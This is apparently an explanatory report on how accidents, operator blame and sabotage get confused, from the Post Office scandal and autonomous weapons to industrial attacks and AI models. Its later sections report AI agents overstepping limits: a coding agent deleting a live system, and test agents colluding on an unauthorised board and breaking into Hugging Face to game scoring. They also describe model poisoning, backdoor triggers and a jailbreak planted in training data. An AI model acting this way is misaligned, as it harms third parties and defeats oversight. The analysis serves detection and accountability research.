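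Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the system creates a false shortfall once in 10,000 balances. It would be right 99.99 per cent of the time and still make about 14 innocent people a year look like thieves. Each of them sees a single loss they can't explain, while the Post Office receives all the complaints and can see a pattern. But helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble.

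The Post Office inquiry has still not published its account of who knew what and when. Its first volume dealt mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation. In July 2026, the inquiry's chair wrote that the other five volumes were still some months away, partly because he must let the people he criticises respond (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. By the end of September 2026, 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*.

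Volkswagen misled regulators for more than a year by inventing a malfunction. At the Post Office, some subpostmasters went to prison even though the malfunction they described was real. Both organisations controlled the software and the records, so each could choose which explanation outsiders heard first. A grid company or an army would have the same choice, and would not always blame the machine.

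### The moral crumple zone

Blaming the machine is awkward for a controller who wants to go on using it, because people will ask why he deployed it. Blaming the nearest operator avoids the question. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it.

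One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps. They had misjudged the water level because the control room had no direct indicator of it, and they relied instead on a tank that stayed full. Managers had let a clogging problem continue for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed.

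Elish argues that the operators were blamed out of proportion to their control, though she doesn't claim they were blameless. She chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often it happens. She also mentions a case that was unresolved when she wrote, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The case ended as she might have expected, with prosecutors deciding that Uber was not criminally liable and the driver pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023.

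A reviewer who approves targets from an automated list is in a similar position to the safety driver. Former officials who blamed analysts for the strike on the school in Minab also spared from blame the people who had decided how quickly the analysts had to work.

### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read about a widely used AI system that hacked bank accounts after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

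The researchers varied who decided what. The table gives the average ratings for blame, and the ratings for causation followed much the same pattern.

| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The user mentioned his plans, and the AI chose both the aim and the method | 49 | 73 |
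| The user asked for money, and a language model directed a separate tool to hack | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

People blamed the user 37 points less when he had asked only for money than when he had ordered the crime, so a controller could avoid much of the blame by hiding an order or keeping it vague. Describing the AI as two components lowered blame on the user further, to 28, even though he had done the same thing.

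Another experiment added a developer who had either run no tests or ignored tests showing that the AI could attack banks. Participants held the developer highly responsible. The AI's responsibility ratings barely changed, but the user's fell, especially when he had asked only for money. An official who can point to a careless supplier could therefore expect to escape some of the blame.

If the order becomes known, however, using a machine may make things worse for the controller. In an earlier experiment in which one human told another to do harm, people generally saw the one who carried it out as the cause. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with their own results, in which people put more of the responsibility on the human who gave the order when an AI carried it out, probably because a human subordinate could have refused. A commander who orders obedient machines to commit a massacre therefore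 has no soldiers to share the blame with.

The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the bank. Participants rated the human's blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. They evidently expect more of people than of machines.

None of this tests whether people believe an excuse, so the figures are better evidence of what a controller gains once people believe him than of how easily he can convince them. Participants knew from the story what everyone had done, whereas after a real blackout the official's instruction is itself in dispute. Henry Brown was also a private customer with no duty to supervise the system, unlike the person in charge of a power grid.

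### Is there an accountability gap?

To convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, a court generally has to find intent, but an autonomous weapon may kill civilians whom nobody meant to attack. Lawyers call the resulting problem the accountability gap. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) describes it as the difficulty of holding individuals criminally responsible when they had little or no control over a weapon's choice of target.

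She is replying to Kevin Jon Heller, who argued in 2023 that the gap is not new. A soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle because he sincerely mistakes it for a tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile goes astray. Heller thinks autonomous weapons are a problem only if they widen the gap that already exists with human soldiers. He expects them to misidentify fewer targets, which would narrow it.

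Bo accepts that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable. She argues that militaries often use the word "mistake" to cover failures throughout the targeting process. After a strike kills civilians, the analyst may blame pressure from the commander, and the commander may blame the analyst's information. AI adds more people to this chain, including programmers and the people who label training data. She also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors as Heller wants, because militaries publish too little about either and the two kinds of error mix. She cites a report in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected fighters. One source said staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

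Heller has the stronger argument about honest errors, if his prediction about accuracy proves correct. A family killed by mistake is no better off because a human soldier did it. But his argument does not cover deliberate misuse. A commander who knowingly sends an autonomous weapon against civilians has the intent that the crime requires, so the law covers him, but that intent is hard to prove. If the weapon is known to hit the wrong target once in 50 attacks, a prosecutor cannot prove beyond reasonable doubt from the strike alone that he meant it. She needs his orders, his messages, or a witness who heard him give the command.

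A controller might also be held liable through command responsibility. Under this doctrine, a military commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits human crews well but is hard to apply to machines, because a weapon cannot commit a crime. Bo notes that many lawyers still treat the commander as the person who will fill the gap in responsibility. She expects courts to rely less on direct intent and more on whether someone ignored a foreseeable risk or failed to supervise. A reckless commander would then be liable even if he blamed a malfunction, because he knew the system was unreliable. But a careful commander could also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a weapon he signed for but could not have understood.

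### What a state owes for its weapons

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that the conduct must be attributable to the state and must break one of its international obligations. Attribution is usually easy. Commanders are organs of the state, so the state answers for their decision to use a weapon, even if they exceeded their orders. It is harder to settle whether the state broke an obligation.

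Pacholska imagines an automatic weapon that guards a military base. One night, villagers with machetes flee an attack, run towards the base and ignore its warnings. In one version, the commander asks his sentries, who wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and he authorises fire. Pacholska considers it defensible that the state has broken no rule, because the commander's mistake was honest and reasonable and he took every feasible precaution. In the other version, the weapon fires without human confirmation. The state is then responsible, because nobody did what was feasible to verify the target. She concludes that where a responsibility gap exists, it comes from the law's tolerance of honest mistakes and not from AI.

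Her conclusion gives governments a dubious incentive to use a sentry who merely repeats the machine's error, because doing so may turn an unlawful attack into an excusable one. A 20-second glance should not count as taking every feasible precaution, but an outsider would need the records to learn how long the glance lasted.

Calling a failure a "malfunction" can also affect whether a state is held responsible. According to Pacholska, lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses it, while an overlooked design flaw can make the state responsible. When an image classifier mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the error comes from how engineers built and trained it, not from a broken part. A government that calls this a malfunction is choosing the category more likely to excuse it. Pacholska also warns against treating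 every failure of military AI as a technical error.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state also cannot rely on *force majeure* if its own conduct helped cause the event or if it had assumed the risk. A government that fields a system it knows to be unreliable has arguably done one of these, so the system's poor record weakens this defense even though it makes an accident more plausible.

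### Accidents between states

If a country's automatic coastal defence sinks a neighbour's warship that was passing lawfully, the government may say that the system mistook the ship for an attacker. International law has not settled whether such a mistake makes the attack lawful. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which on a literal reading leaves no room for mistakes. Some lawyers would excuse a mistake that was honest and objectively reasonable. For an automated system, that excuse would depend largely on how carefully the state had tested and secured it before the attack. The United States pleaded mistake after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

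The neighbour has to judge the claim within hours and cannot wait eight years to decide whether it is at war. A claim that the attack was an accident is weak evidence, because a guilty government would make it too. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. If guilty and innocent governments are equally likely to call it an accident, the claim leaves that estimate at 30 per cent.

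An offer to open the weapon's logs would be more informative. If 60 per cent of innocent governments would make the offer but only 10 per cent of guilty ones, an offer would lower the probability that the attack was deliberate to about 7 per cent, and a refusal would raise it to 49 per cent. But an innocent government also has a good reason to refuse, because an adversary could learn from the logs how the weapon identifies targets and how to fool it. The government could also signal its innocence by taking the same type of weapon out of service, but that would leave the coast undefended during a crisis.

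On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile without a warhead flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed, hurting nobody. Two days later, India said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, but India investigated alone. In August, India dismissed three air force officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures. Its official explanation had changed from a technical malfunction to the officers' conduct. Pakistan did not retaliate. It could see that a single unarmed missile was unlikely to be the start of a war, but it would have had less reason for calm if the missile had killed people during a crisis.

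If a controller lies first, its later claim of an accident is harder to believe. After Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people, Iran denied it for three days. It then admitted to a mistake, and its investigators later blamed a missile unit's misaligned radar and errors by the unit's crew. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but Canada and other countries that lost citizens still rejected Iran's account as incomplete. An Iranian court sentenced the unit's commander to 13 years in prison, and many of the victims' families believe more senior people escaped punishment.

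### When the excuse holds

Blaming a malfunction is most likely to work when errors are common, the accused keeps the records and no outsider can investigate. The errors also have to be known. Errors in the Post Office's Horizon system were common, but subpostmasters could not use them as a defence while the Post Office denied that they existed. A controller who owns the error reports can publish them to excuse his own decisions, but can also withhold them from an operator who needs the same defence.

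When a power grid runs short of electricity, its frequency drops, and anyone with a cheap instrument can record this from a wall socket. If an official blames a regional blackout on a shortage that the controller wrongly detected, a university's recordings could show that the frequency was normal throughout. That would rule out a real shortage, but investigators would still need the controller's log to check whether it had a false reading.

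Outsiders investigating a military strike usually have only weapon fragments, satellite images and witnesses. From these they can establish which missile hit a school and what the building looked like from above, but rarely whether someone chose the school, approved it without looking or changed the data that put it on the target list.

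## Why is compromise hard to tell from ordinary failure?

Even operators, who have logs that outsiders lack, can mistake sabotage for a fault, because a hidden change usually causes harm through parts that also fail on their own. For example, a pump may stop or an alarm may stay silent because someone tampered with it or because it broke.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons defines failure to include cyberattacks, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) as well as malfunctions and coding errors. The United Nations disarmament institute (UNIDIR) adopts this definition in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). Grouping these causes together makes sense for a commander, because in every case the weapon is doing something he did not intend, but it is less useful to the engineers who have to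 fix the weapon. After a coding error they correct the code, but after a compromise they also have to find the intruder, who could otherwise undo the repair. UNIDIR adds that the parts of a complex system are so interconnected that operators often cannot tell which one has failed.

### How much one clue proves

Two calculations with invented numbers illustrate the problem. In the first, compromise causes 1 in 1,000 of a grid controller's harmful failures. After one failure, engineers discover that the controller had restarted without explanation. Such restarts occur in 50% of compromises but only 5% of ordinary failures, so they are ten times as likely after a compromise.

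Out of 100,000 failures, 100 are compromises, and 50 of these show the clue. The other 99,900 are ordinary, and 4,995 of them show it too. Only about 1 per cent of the failures with the clue (50 of 5,045) are therefore compromises. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer by multiplying the odds of compromise by ten, from 1:999 to 10:999.

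Another independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 9 per cent, and one more would raise it to 50 per cent. But clues are often not independent. A tired technician who restarts the controller in a hurry may also install the wrong file and forget to record it, producing three clues without any attack.

As with the election blackout, the starting probability of compromise depends on how reliable the system is. If the controller had only 10 ordinary failures for each compromise, instead of about 1,000, the unexplained restart alone would raise the probability of compromise to 50 per cent.

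### How long extra errors take to show

Engineers can also ignore the individual failures and watch whether the total rises. In the second calculation, a system makes 10 harmful errors a month, and tampering adds 2. Totals vary by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the expected total. The engineers accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the tampering. The number of months they need, *n*, then satisfies

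10*n* + 1.64√(10*n*) = 12*n* − 0.84√(12*n*).

After about 16 months, the error total that an untouched system exceeds only 5 per cent of the time equals the total that a tampered one exceeds 80 per cent of the time. By then, the tampering has caused about 32 extra errors.

Now suppose the system makes only 0.1 errors a month without tampering, and the tampering is the same as before. The engineers can raise the alarm if they see two or more errors within two months. An untouched system has that many in under 2 per cent of two-month periods, and a tampered one in about 92 per cent. If they repeat the test every two months, they have about a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each year. Unreliability makes compromise harder to detect, because the same tampering takes eight times as long to detect in the system that errs more.

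Counting errors to detect tampering assumes that the ordinary error rate stays constant, which it rarely does. Heatwaves, new equipment and software updates can all raise it, so a higher count shows that something has changed but not that someone has tampered with the system.

Neither calculation helps against a single decisive act. An attacker who blacks out one region on election day adds only one error to the total, and any evidence of the attack emerges after the polls have closed. Counting errors also helps little with an air-defence battery that fires only a few times in a war.

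### Six investigations

Investigators rarely have reliable figures for either calculation. The table shows how they did in six cases, three of which turned out to be sabotage.

| Case | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Delay | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy sewage system, 2000 | Installation errors | Sabotage by the installer's former engineer | Nearly two months | Radio messages from a station number that no real station used |
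| Natanz centrifuges, 2009–10 | Probably bad parts or workmanship | The Stuxnet worm | About 17 months | Analysis of the worm's code |
| Saudi refinery, 2017 | Equipment failure | The Triton malware | About two months | Traffic between networks that should have been separate |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | Hacking from Russia | Ordinary pump failure | 12 days | The contractor confirmed that the suspicious login was his |
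| Oldsmar water plant, 2021 | Attempted poisoning by a hacker | Probably an employee's mistake | About two years | No confirmed intrusion, and a former official's account |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Unknown, with an attack suspected | Runaway high voltage | Seven weeks | Grid recordings and inspection of computers |

### Sabotage that passed for a fault

#### Maroochy

In early 2000, Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, had a new radio-controlled system for its 142 sewage pumping stations. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the system had never had more than three or four faults a day until late January, when the number rose sharply.

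The rise was easy to see, but it could have had an innocent cause because the system was new. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge, recalled that it was easier at first to blame installation errors, according to Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. The installer, Hunter Watertech, reinstalled all the software and checked the system, but settings at the pumping stations kept changing in ways that the system could not have produced automatically.

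The system kept no logs, so Hunter Watertech began recording its radio traffic. An employee, Mr Yager, traced the corrupting messages to pumping station 14, went there, and found it in working order with no sign of tampering. He then changed the station's number from 14 to 3, so that any later message from "station 14" had to come from an impostor. When the system malfunctioned again on 16 March, he found himself communicating with a sender that was still using the number 14.

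Yager had created a clue that an ordinary fault was very unlikely to produce. An unexplained restart might be ten times more likely after a compromise, but messages from an abandoned number replying to his own were perhaps thousands of times more likely. This evidence matters especially because his employer had installed the system and had an obvious interest in blaming an outsider.

The harm continued after the cause was known. The intruder switched to another number and briefly shut Yager's computer out of the network. Ten days later, while technicians were running pumps by hand, a station overflowed and spilled about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. On 23 April, police stopped a car driven by Vitek Boden, who had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor until he resigned in December. The council had refused him a job in January. The car contained a laptop, a two-way radio and a stolen pump-station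 computer set to number 4, the number the intruder had used that evening. According to Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, a handmade cable worth 25 Australian dollars also helped convict him because it showed that he had the technical ability.

Boden argued in court that malfunctions or council employees could have caused some of the messages. He pointed to three identical messages sent on one day, only one of which the prosecution attributed to him. An engineer who had worked on the installation testified that the other two probably came from people trying to repair the damage, so the repairs and the sabotage may have left identical traces. The argument failed, and the Queensland Court of Appeal (2002) records 30 convictions, 27 of them for misusing a restricted computer, and a two-year sentence.

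Even the end of the attack was not entirely clear. Abrams and Weiss write that the problems it caused stopped when Boden was arrested, but according to Idaho National Laboratory, the number of faults did not return to normal until October. Both can be true if his changes had caused further trouble that took staff months to fix. An engineer who looked only at the number of faults in May might have wrongly concluded that Boden was not responsible.

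#### Stuxnet

The centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz broke down often even without sabotage. According to Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), the plant had about 8,700 centrifuges and normally replaced about 800 a year. By 2009, a computer worm later named Stuxnet was changing the speed of some centrifuges so that they failed, while operators saw normal readings on their screens. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the planners expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. The Iranians eventually trusted their instruments so little that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw.

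Footage from international inspectors' cameras outside the centrifuge halls indicated that workers had replaced between 1,000 and 2,000 machines within a few months, when about 200 in three months would have been normal. Chance alone would not explain that many replacements, but a batch of defective parts could have. The saboteurs could have avoided even this sign by causing only 20 extra failures a year, because normal yearly totals of around 800 already vary by about 28 in either direction.

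A security company in Belarus found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. By November, the American company Symantec had found that the code searched for equipment that drives motors at the very high speeds used in uranium enrichment. An ordinary defect would not search for specific equipment, so this finding was proof of sabotage that counting failures could not provide.

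#### Triton

In June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a huge refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Everything else seemed to be working normally, according to E&E News. The controller, a Triconex unit from the French company Schneider Electric, automatically stops a plant in dangerous conditions. A needless shutdown alarms people less than a failure to shut down would.

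Accounts of the June investigation conflict. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the later shutdown, says that Schneider examined the controller's logs and mechanics and blamed a mechanical failure. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. It said the customer removed the processors, whose memory cleared once they lost power, and sent them to a laboratory in California, which found no fault. If Schneider is right, removing the processors destroyed the evidence. In both accounts, the controller went back into service without anyone discovering the intruders.

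The next shutdown, on 4 August (Dark Reading gives the 7th), involved six controllers. This time engineers searched more widely and noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the workstations that ran the plant, which should have been isolated from each other. Investigators then found Triton, malicious software written for the safety controllers.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) says the Triton malware was designed to let the refinery run unsafely while everything appeared normal, but instead caused a fault that triggered two shutdowns. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy* adds that the first shutdown came within minutes of the installation. The timing would have been a strong clue only to someone who knew about the installation.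 These are allegations from an indictment, not a court's findings.

After the investigators established that it was an attack, they still had to work out who was behind it. At first they could not rule out an employee. Suspicion then moved to Iranian hackers, who had probed the refinery's networks and whose government had an obvious motive. The security company FireEye eventually named a Russian state research institute, although relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving.

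The investigators in June missed the attack, which might never have come to light if Triton had worked as intended. Boden kept sending messages for weeks after engineers had begun to record them, and Stuxnet spread to computers where strangers could study it. A saboteur who acts once and makes no mistakes may never appear in a list of known cases, so such lists probably understate how often sabotage is mistaken for a fault.

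### Faults that passed for an attack

Engineers who remember Maroochy may make the opposite error and mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. In November 2011, a pump burned out at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. Someone found in the logs that a user had connected from a Russian internet address five months earlier. A state intelligence centre reported that hackers had broken in and damaged the pump. Joe Weiss, who had co-written the Maroochy case study, made the report public, and newspapers described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack on an American utility.

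The username beside the Russian IP address belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He had been on holiday in Russia with his family when the utility asked him to look at some data, so he logged in. Nobody called him before the report came out. Twelve days after the date on the report, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI announced they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

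To judge how strongly a login from Russia suggested hacking, the analysts needed to ask both how often hackers leave such a trace and how often a utility's log contains something equally strange for an innocent reason. Over five months, the innocent cases are probably quite common. The five-month gap between the login and the pump failure should have weakened the clue further, since a login minutes before the failure would have been much stronger evidence.

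The incident in Oldsmar, a small Florida city, took longer to explain. On 5 February 2021, an operator at its water plant reported that someone had taken control of his mouse and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used in small doses, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He changed it back immediately. Three days later the county sheriff said the plant had been hacked, and within a week federal agencies had issued a national warning.

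In 2023, the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, called the incident a non-event and attributed it to an employee. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. A mistake is now the more likely explanation, and accidentally typing "11" in front of 100 would produce exactly 11,100. But this isn't certain, because Braithwaite had an interest in playing the matter down and the plant used software that allowed remote access. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Oldsmar* (2025) still treats the event as an attack.

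Residents were probably safe whether the change was an intrusion or a mistake. Plant officials said it would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply, and Idaho National Laboratory notes that the plant had alarms for dangerous chemical levels. The operator could reverse the change without knowing who had made it. Deciding whether to disconnect the plant's remote access would have been harder, because that was necessary after an intrusion but only an inconvenience after a mistake at the keyboard.

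### Ruling out an attack

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. The next day, the Spanish grid operator provisionally ruled out a cyberattack, but the prime minister said the government had not excluded any explanation, and a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. On 17 June, seven weeks after the blackout, a government committee reported that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. It blamed rising voltage, which made power stations disconnect to protect themselves, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Too few plants had been available to hold the voltage down, and some of those had not done so as the rules required.

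"No evidence" is a weak finding by itself, since a skilled intruder tries not to leave any. The committee's conclusion is stronger because it combines two investigations. Engineers reconstructed the collapse from recordings made across the grid and found that the known behaviour of the equipment was enough to explain it. Security specialists separately searched the computers of grid and power companies for intruders. Neither investigation would have been enough alone, because a complete physical explanation does not rule out that someone started the collapse deliberately, and a search that finds nothing may have missed something.

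Operators could not wait for any of this. They had restored nearly all of Spain's supply by the following morning, when nobody could rule out that an attacker was still inside the system. If they had been using an automated controller, they would have had to decide whether to leave it on. It could have sped up the recovery, but a compromised one could have caused another collapse.

### AI models and AI agents

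Engineers at Maroochy realised that something was wrong because they knew what the pump settings should be. They would have no comparable list of correct behaviour for an AI model that learned from data. When the model gives strange advice, the cause may be tampering, a gap in its training or a recent update. Engineers can compare the model's files with the approved copy, but this does not expose hidden behaviour that the approved copy already contained.

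An attacker can also corrupt a document the model consults rather than the model itself. Thapa and colleagues point out that other tools may then reuse the false information, which delays containment and complicates recovery. Investigators may find the same error in several systems and mistake it for independent confirmation. The operator and the AI supplier may also disagree about who has to investigate.

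Intent is also hard to judge when an AI agent, which carries out long tasks with software tools, takes a harmful action that no human ordered. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud computing business. A coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided that deleting and rebuilding the live system was the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. The paper describes the agent as working as designed. An angry employee could have left much the same log entries, so the main evidence against sabotage is the harmless task that the agent had received.

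A larger incident followed in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI ran the agents and held their records, but its technical report on the incident says the company did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

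The research organisation METR published its findings on the agents' behaviour in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, not to steal the answers.

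Investigators of human crimes seldom have such a record of what the suspects wrote to one another while planning. This is good evidence of purpose but not conclusive, because an agent's written reasoning may leave out what actually drives its behaviour. Hugging Face, the victim, had no access to the record, so an attack by agents pursuing a better test score could have looked very similar to one ordered by a hostile government.

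The same event can also belong in different categories for different organisations. Hugging Face treated the incident as a break-in by an outsider and had to close the way in. For OpenAI, it was harmful behaviour by its own system that nobody had requested, so the company had to find out why its agents had tried to get in.

Before that attack, Bollinger and colleagues had interviewed 14 experts about signs that an AI system is operating outside human control. They rate round-the-clock activity at inhuman speed as weak evidence because a person with a simple script can produce it. They give more weight to a system doing far more than a task requires, or using great skill for a trivial purpose. The attack on Hugging Face fits the second sign well, since few human groups with that much skill would spend it on learning how a test is scored. These ratings are expert opinion, and when the paper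 appeared in June, its framework had not yet been tested on a confirmed case.

Bollinger and colleagues also warn that operators lose track of what useful agents have done. An operator who no longer knows what an agent normally does is unlikely to notice when its behavior changes.

### What the common signs can show

For every sign of tampering, investigators should ask how often it would appear if nobody had tampered. They can answer more reliably if they copy a device's memory and logs before repairing it and have a record of its normal behaviour.

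| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Failures that start minutes after an unexplained connection, or on the day of an election, make deliberate action more likely. | Faults also cluster after installations, updates and heatwaves. A suspicious event months earlier, as in Illinois, is weak evidence. |
| Who benefits | A motive helps investigators decide whom to examine first. | It does not show that the person acted, since people also profit from accidents. At the Saudi refinery, motive pointed towards Iran and the technical evidence towards Russia. |
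| Selectivity | Repeated harm to one party's districts, or code that searches for one type of machine, is hard to explain by chance. | One event shows no pattern. Biased data or a shared design flaw can also hit the same group every time. |
| Mismatch between independent sensors | At least one reading is false. People watching the centrifuges at Natanz could see what the screens did not show. | It does not reveal whether a sensor broke or someone falsified its reading. Agreement proves little if all the readings pass through one compromised computer. |
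| Unexplained changes to software or logs | Something altered the system, and the time of the change may show who had access. | Hurried maintenance leaves similar traces, as at Maroochy. Unchanged software may have been compromised from the start, and an intruder may have deleted the relevant entries. |

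## Can testing reveal that an AI model has been tampered with?

Testing can expose some backdoors in AI models. But whoever plants a backdoor chooses what triggers it, and testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it by chance. Finding no backdoor is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the model. Engineers can learn more by examining the model's internals and history, if the developer gives them access.

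### Learned numbers instead of written rules

An engineer who suspects that ordinary software has been tampered with can read its code. If someone has programmed a grid controller to black out a region on election day, some line of the program has to check the date. Finding that line may take months, but an engineer who reads it will understand it.

A language model has no such line of code. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model's output fits the training data. A rule about election day would be spread across many weights, none of which means anything alone. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that security tools can flag a changed line of code, whereas poisoned training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious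 trace. Researchers are trying to translate weights into terms people can understand, but according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, their findings are not yet accepted across the field.

### Where someone could alter a model

An attacker can tamper with a model through its training data, much of which comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on, and that this let users get around the model's safety rules. The data for later stages of training is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, but Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully.

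An intruder could also replace the finished model with an altered one. Even routine work creates an opening, because engineers often compress models to run on small computers, such as those in vehicles. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites research in which compression set off the harmful behaviour. A laboratory that tested only the full-sized model would have missed it.

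Attackers can also target the model's standing instructions, which an operator writes once and the software adds to every conversation, or its live inputs, such as documents, sensor readings and camera images. In a 2017 experiment that Smith and Ingram describe, a backdoored image classifier classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign had a yellow square on it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain marking, then fails to attack.

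### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would have to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for the largest models because they train on more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

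The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no difference. The 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is of little use to a saboteur, and models with 13 billion weights are small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But they also taught an existing assistant a more dangerous behaviour, obeying harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This held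 even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Developers can filter their data, but even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can flag far more harmless documents than poisoned ones. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless ones would flag about 155,000 documents, far too many for people to read. The developer could discard them all, but would not learn whether there had been an attack.

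A filter that misses a few poisoned documents does not help much either. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if it let through 1 in 1,000, the attacker could publish 1,000 times as many. Those documents would still make up only about 0.0003 per cent of the text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The calculation assumes that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for models hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. They also cite a recent attack, Phantom Transfer, that hides the poison so well that an AI judge failed to filter it out even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

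### What a clean test is worth

If testers send a grid company's model a million typical prompts and see nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that it misbehaves on fewer than 3 in a million such prompts. But an attacker will send an atypical prompt, containing a trigger that makes the model misbehave. If the trigger is a string of eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a million guesses have roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of including the right one.

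The value of a clean test depends on how likely the test was to find a backdoor if there was one. Let *p* be the probability of a backdoor before the test and *d* the probability that the test would find it. If the test never gives false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

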